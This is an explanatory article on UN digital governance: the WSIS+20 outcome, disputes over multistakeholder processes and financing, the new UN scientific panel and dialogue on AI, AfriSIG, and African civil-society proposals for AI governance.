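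Governments did not let anyone else follow these talks. The ambassadors had supported an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which tried to connect the consultations with the negotiations, but even its members could not sit in the room as silent observers. Few governments had attended the consultations with non-governmental participants. Comments did influence the drafts, which meets part of step 8, but commenters could not see what happened to their comments in the final week.

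In the final text, all 193 member states took note of the São Paulo Guidelines. Kleinwächter considers this a small but important step, and counts 51 references in the text to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach, up from 22 in the Tunis agreement. But taking note does not commit governments to anything, and these governments had just finished negotiating behind closed doors.

The G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, had insisted on a task force on financing. The United States, the European Union and Britain opposed an independent new institution. The compromise was to invite the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to set up an internal task force, which has until 2027 to assess gaps and recommend stronger ways to finance digital development in poorer countries. Esterhuysen's side got a task force but no money, and the ITU has been studying such gaps for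 more than 30 years. Kleinwächter calls the result a reasonable compromise but a "very weak proposal".

Kleinwächter and Esterhuysen also differ on how to close the digital divide. He thinks it mainly requires incentives for private investment and fair partnerships between companies and governments. He cites the failure of the Digital Solidarity Fund, a voluntary fund that grew out of the original summit and collapsed in 2009. Esterhuysen said in Kyoto that existing business models were not succeeding and that mobile operators had reached "a kind of ceiling" in extending access. She added that African countries were spending more on average on debt payments than on public health, so their governments could hardly fill the gap.

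The fund's failure is evidence against relying on voluntary donations, but not evidence that private investment will reach people who cannot afford a connection. Esterhuysen's case for other funding is stronger for those people than for areas where a company could profit with a little help. She has not yet said how much public or international money would be needed, or who should provide it.

Public money would not automatically give people more say either. Renata Avila of the Open Knowledge Foundation warned at the 2024 IGF that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank discuss digital projects with finance ministers in closed meetings. She said that civil society is usually the last to know, and that the decision is hard to reverse once a government has signed for a loan.

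### Do multistakeholder processes favour corporations?

Some of the Compact's critics distrust the multistakeholder approach itself. Megan Kathure, a Kenyan researcher, told the Kyoto session that many people believed past choices in internet governance had helped large technology companies rise and that multistakeholder processes had achieved little. She said the UN had overlooked these companies' power to set agendas in its proposals, and she wanted consequences for states and companies that failed to act. Nandini Chami of IT for Change said multistakeholderism had become "an empty signifier", and asked how it could make corporations responsible for human rights when platforms might offer only loose commitments.

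Belli argued that such commitments are weak because executives of listed companies have a legal duty to their shareholders, so they will put profit ahead of any promise that the law does not enforce. On this view, a company may take part in good faith and still have no reason to give up a profitable practice.

Dennis Redeker of the University of Bremen presented a survey of about 17,500 people in 41 countries. About 60 per cent thought technical experts should contribute to the Compact, and only 20 per cent thought businesses should. Respondents also believed that businesses had more influence than they should. Redeker recruited respondents through Facebook and Instagram, so the results do not represent whole populations. They also measure what people believed about the consultation rather than who actually influenced it.

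Esterhuysen told the session that she agreed with everything Kathure, Chami and the other speakers in its critical round had said, but did not think people should only criticise. She wanted the UN to stop using multistakeholder participation "as a brand" and to open it to many more groups, from community organisations to researchers. She also rejected the assumption that engineers side with corporations, saying that they often do not. At the 2024 IGF she similarly said that business is much more diverse than the largest technology companies. One of her speakers that day, Jimson Olufuye, represented an alliance of African technology firms.

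This is a good answer to people who treat all companies as having the same interests, but it does not fully answer Kathure and Chami. A large company can pay staff to attend every meeting, while a community group may struggle to attend one, and inviting more groups does not change that. In Kyoto, Esterhuysen did call for market regulation that would let more companies compete, and for governments to have the resources to carry out what they agree. Both would have to come mainly from governments, which is one reason she does not want multistakeholder processes to replace multilateral ones.

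Other speakers value the UN's negotiations because governments lead them. Gill argued that only a few countries and corporations have the resources to follow digital policy in many forums, and that more than 160 countries should not have to go from one to the next. A government representative at the 2024 IGF wanted to keep the UN's science and technology commission as a place for governments alongside the IGF, and said that many developing countries shared this opinion. The representative had grown to like the IGF because anyone could raise an issue there, but still saw a need for an intergovernmental body to follow up. A small state also has formal equality with large states in a UN negotiation, but no such equality when it deals with a large company.

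Esterhuysen accepts much of this. She said in 2024 that too many forums make it hard to participate, and her article with Betancourt ends with a call for "better, more inclusive and accountable multilateral governance". In Kyoto she said multilateral and multistakeholder governance were both "imperfect in their own ways", and wanted them to complement each other. She disagrees with governments that treat their right to decide as a reason to exclude everyone else. Governments could let observers watch negotiations and publish their reasons for rejecting comments without giving up any votes. They would have less privacy for bargaining, which may matter most when they are struggling to agree on any text at all, as they were in the last week of WSIS+20.

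## The UN's AI bodies and the place of the Global South

In the Global Digital Compact, governments also promised a UN panel of experts to assess the evidence on artificial intelligence and a regular UN meeting for countries to discuss AI policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither body can make rules, so what poorer countries gain will depend on which evidence the experts examine and which problems governments agree to discuss.

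### How the two bodies came about

Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, which could only make recommendations. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika of Google. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*. The advisory body found that governments were cooperating more on AI but leaving out the Global South. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the existing frameworks came from bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe, and applied only to small groups of states.

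Governments accepted both ideas in the Compact but left the details to the General Assembly. In December 2024 Isabel de Sola of the UN technology envoy's office told the IGF that Costa Rica and Spain would lead this work, according to the captions in the IGF's *Fit for Future* (2024). On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, establishing the two bodies.

It appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the journalist who also sat on the first IGF Leadership Panel. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, the 40 members come from all five UN regions and have backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society, governments, international organisations and the technical community. They present an assessment to each Dialogue. General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock told a UN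 briefing that they also update the Assembly up to twice a year. Outsiders can respond to the Panel's reports, but only the members decide what goes into them.

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have more than one member, with two each. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute nevertheless considers the Panel more representative of the Global North than of the rest of the world. The African members include the South African researcher Vukosi Marivate, as SAPeople reported in *South Africa's Vukosi Marivate joins global experts on UN artificial intelligence panel* (2026). Three members are research partners in a programme on AI for development that the Canadian research funder IDRC runs with the British foreign ministry.

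All UN member states may take part in the Dialogue. Companies, civil society, academics and engineers may also participate if they register, but the arrangements can change from one session to the next. Global Partners Digital rates the process "partly open". Before the 2026 session the organisers also accepted written submissions, which helped organisations that could not afford to travel. They grouped the discussion into four subjects:

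- the opportunities AI offers and its social, economic and cultural effects;
- gaps between countries in skills, infrastructure and access;
- safety, and whether different countries' rules can work together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital thinks this reduces its political weight. This arrangement also spares governments the kind of line-by-line dispute that nearly prevented agreement on the WSIS+20 text, but it lets the co-chairs choose what to report. The summaries will inform a review of the Compact in 2027. Research ICT Africa hopes the Dialogue will produce shared norms and perhaps resolutions, but a resolution would have to come from a body such as the General Assembly, where only governments vote.

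### Esterhuysen's remarks on AI and human rights

Esterhuysen's recorded remarks on AI are few and short. They include her comment in Kyoto in 2023 on the Hollywood strikers, her reference in Geneva in 2025 to people's fear of AI, and her 2026 proposal with Cassa to link the IGF to the new AI bodies. She does not set out a view in any of these on how governments should regulate AI or who should sit on the Panel.

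In December 2024, as governments were starting to design the two bodies, she opened an IGF session on digital cooperation. She said there was consensus against creating new institutions where some already existed, but that people had perhaps spent too little time looking for gaps. Either point could be used in an argument about the AI bodies, but she did not mention AI in her opening.

Other speakers at the session did discuss AI. A government representative suggested adding an "action line" on AI to WSIS, which has eleven such fields of work, each led by UN agencies. This could bring AI processes together without replacing any expert group. Nandini Chami of IT for Change asked how civil society could have a meaningful voice in future AI bodies and how to prevent a small elite from capturing them.

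Esterhuysen's definition of digital justice at that session is a better guide to her approach to human rights. She wanted "more social, more economic, and more political equality", and described the original WSIS vision as centred on people, oriented towards development and respectful of human rights. Human-rights lawyers distinguish civil and political rights, such as free expression and privacy, from economic and social rights, such as education, health and work. The UN also recognises a right to development, which entitles people to take part in economic and social progress and to share its benefits. Esterhuysen did not use these legal terms in her definition, but it goes beyond civil and political rights because it covers people's living conditions as well as their say in decisions.

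Alison Gillwald, executive director of Research ICT Africa, made the legal point more directly at the IGF in June 2025. She said that debates about data concentrate on "first generation" rights and individual privacy, and pay too little attention to collective harms, according to the captions in the IGF's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025). In Africa, she said, these harms come mainly from exclusion, since more than half the population is offline. Her argument matters for AI because a system may handle people's language or illness badly if they are missing from the data used to train it. Privacy laws do little for these people because they protect those whose data a company already holds.

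### Should companies sit on the scientific panel?

In February 2025, while governments were still designing both bodies, APC gave its position on them in a UN survey response written with IT for Change, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa. The response represents the five organisations and is not evidence of Esterhuysen's own views.

The groups wanted the Panel to study AI's effects on human rights, the economy, politics and the environment, including harms to groups such as Indigenous people. According to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey*, they also asked for strict rules on conflicts of interest. They would exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" but let the Panel consult companies independently. Donors would have no influence over the Panel's agenda, and part of the funding would help people from poorer regions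 participate on equal terms.

This can be reconciled with the multistakeholder approach, in which companies help make policy alongside everyone else, because people have different reasons to trust a forum and a scientific panel. At the IGF, everyone knows that a company's representative speaks for the company, and anyone can answer. Members of a scientific panel sign joint findings, so a reader cannot tell who softened a sentence or why. A government deciding whether to regulate a product has good reason to want an assessment that the manufacturer did not help write, though the manufacturer can still submit evidence.

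The case for excluding business is weaker if the Panel also recommends policy, as the five groups wanted. They hoped it would contribute to a common global approach to AI standards and regulation. Choosing among policies means weighing people's interests as well as evidence, and a company could fairly ask why civil society should have members on the Panel if business may not.

"Industry-backed" is also hard to define. A definition limited to current employees misses a professor whose laboratory depends on a technology company's money, while one that covers anyone with industry funding could exclude many of the people who know the most advanced systems best. Esterhuysen sat on the cyberspace commission whose first funders included Microsoft. A blanket rule would also treat an engineer at a small African firm the same as one at Google, although Esterhuysen has often stressed how much businesses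 differ.

Some Panel members have a background in business, which shows that governments did not adopt a blanket exclusion. How the Panel reaches its conclusions therefore matters more. ARTICLE 19 had advised against requiring consensus, which it feared would produce the lowest common denominator. In ARTICLE 19's statement of 2 April, *Informal consultations with stakeholders* (2025), its head of UN work, Anna Oosterlinck, asked for conclusions that reflected the members' different perspectives. Under such a rule, a member with ties to a company could dissent but not block a finding. Oosterlinck also wanted the Panel to be free from political influence, which barring companies would not reduce.

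### New bodies or existing ones

ARTICLE 19 proposed building both the Panel and the Dialogue into existing UN structures such as the IGF and drawing on the expertise of the UN human rights office and the ITU. It wanted online participation to be a standard option and asked both bodies to examine how a few actors had gained so much of the world's computing power, data, expertise and money.

APC and its partners made the narrower proposal that the Dialogue take place within or alongside existing processes, including WSIS, the IGF and others on labour, human rights and the environment. The Panel would coordinate with those processes but remain institutionally independent.

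The narrower version is more convincing. The Dialogue resembles the IGF, since both are for discussion and neither adopts binding texts, and a shared meeting would save people a trip. An official from the UN's economic commission for Africa told the 2024 IGF session that African participants had limited resources to follow so many processes. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government said there that each layer of complexity made a process less inclusive. But the IGF is poorly suited to hosting a scientific panel, which needs secure funding and has to reject weak evidence. The IGF depends on voluntary contributions, including from business, and its strength is that anyone may raise any subject.

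Governments instead made the Dialogue a separate process. The ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's executive office jointly provide its secretariat. Cassa and Esterhuysen propose that the IGF host wider consultation for the Dialogue, which would achieve some of what ARTICLE 19 wanted if governments paid attention to the results.

### AfriSIG and the skills to take part

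Esterhuysen's practical answer to exclusion is AfriSIG, a yearly course run by APC, Research ICT Africa and the African Union Commission, according to AfriSIG's *Anriette Esterhuysen*. Open processes are of limited use to people who do not know which body is deciding what, when it accepts comments or whom to ask for a draft. At the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2025, for example, outsiders received the draft resolution only because civil society knew enough to complain.

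The AfriSIG (2025) programme had 18 sessions, and its theme was the role of data in Africa's digital future. Esterhuysen taught the opening class on the history, principles and institutions of internet governance, and helped teach the session on WSIS+20, whose negotiations were then under way. Other teachers explained how the internet works, who manages its names and numbers, and why many Africans who have coverage remain offline. There were also classes on human rights, corporate accountability, cybercrime, journalism and the environment.

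The course includes a practical exercise, which in 2025 covered the Compact and a working group on data governance at the same UN commission. The group's chair, Peter Major, and two of its members, Anita Gurumurthy and Mohamed Farahat, joined the introductory session online, so the school's fellows (its participants) could hear about a UN process from people taking part in it. The programme alone doesn't show whether the course gets results. A better measure would be how many former fellows later join such groups or national delegations, and whether they change anything there.

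The 2025 course approached AI largely through data. Esterhuysen and Mpho Moyo taught the basic concepts of data governance. A later class covered African frameworks for data and AI, with presenters from the African Union and GIZ, the German development agency. Another class covered gender and internet governance "through an AI lens". Starting with data makes sense, because an African regulator may have no authority over a foreign company's model but can set rules for the health records or public archives that the company wants to use.

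### South Africa's G20 presidency

South Africa held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2025. Non-government groups follow the G20 through parallel tracks, including the C20 for civil society, the B20 for business and the T20 for think tanks. The IGF plan for a June 2025 roundtable on the presidency lists Esterhuysen as an organiser and as a speaker for the C20 and APC. The roundtable's three subjects were digital inclusion, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and "Just Artificial Intelligence". Each track would have five minutes on each of two subjects, compared with the two-minute statements Esterhuysen criticises at the UN. The session's captions do not identify her among the speakers.

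A few weeks later, on 11 July, she questioned Brazilian and South African officials at a meeting in Geneva, though not about AI. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025), which misspells her name, she asked Jim Paterson of the South African government what he wanted people to remember the presidency for, and suggested digital equality. She then asked whether the two countries would help put financing on the WSIS+20 agenda. "Financing is the big unfinished business from the WSIS process," she said.

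Paterson thought it was too late to raise financing in that year's G20. Marcelo Martinez, a Brazilian diplomat, explained why it was difficult in general. At the UN, governments treat digital policy as part of development, so they refer any request for money to separate conferences on financing for development. In the G20, several countries object that the digital working group has no mandate to discuss financing. Brazil had got around this objection by launching an initiative on climate information that became a fund at UNESCO without a G20 label. But the problem Esterhuysen had raised remained, since more than 500 projects applied to the fund and only Brazil had paid in.

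The two presidencies did change the agenda on AI. Martinez recalled that governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain mainly discussed risks, so Brazil used its 2024 presidency to ask who would share the benefits. South Africa continued this work. Paterson said his government was examining how poor design and poor data could worsen inequality, and how researchers and small firms could get the data they need. He said developers could, for example, use recordings held by South Africa's public broadcaster to build language models in indigenous languages.

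Most African countries are not G20 members. Martinez called Brazil's G20 presidency both "an opportunity and a contradiction", because a country that believes in the UN was using a small group of countries to influence everyone else. The AI Dialogue includes the other countries, though the G20's members still have most of the money.

### What African organisations wanted from the first Dialogue

Before the Dialogue met in July 2026, three African organisations set out what they wanted from it, so their statements do not assess the meeting itself.

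The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa, warned that AI could displace indigenous knowledge because developers include too little material from African languages and cultures in the most advanced models. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the center asked for regular assessments of the evidence for each region, covering public opinion, access to AI, skills and safety testing, and suggested that the Panel lead this work. This may be the easiest of all the proposals to carry out, because the Panel already has to produce an annual assessment and could add regional evidence without a new agreement among governments.

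CIPESA (2026), which works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa, published a much more ambitious joint statement by two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The coalitions argue that a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply low-paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want a binding treaty on transnational corporations and a moratorium on the AI systems most dangerous to human rights, including autonomous weapons and tools that identify people from a distance by their faces or bodies. They also apply the principle from climate negotiations that all countries share responsibility but richer ones carry more of the burden, so rich countries would commit to supporting AI infrastructure and models that people in the South develop themselves.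 A publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would give researchers in developing countries access to computing power.

The Dialogue cannot grant any of these demands. Its co-chairs can record a call for a moratorium, but governments would have to agree on one elsewhere. Public computing needs a funder, and governments had just finished the WSIS+20 review without committing new money to digital development. The coalitions can still use the Dialogue to find governments willing to pursue one of the demands in a forum with more power.

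Research ICT Africa directed much of its advice at African governments. By mid-2026 more than 80 countries had AI strategies or laws, and several international organisations had overlapping programmes, so powerful actors could choose the venue that suited them. An African government negotiating alone with the European Union, the United States or China has little leverage. The think tank wanted African delegations to arrive with a common position and insist on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as their reference point. It also wanted independent national institutions that could enforce rules on companies and governments and offer redress, because some states regulate AI while using it in ways that undermine democracy.
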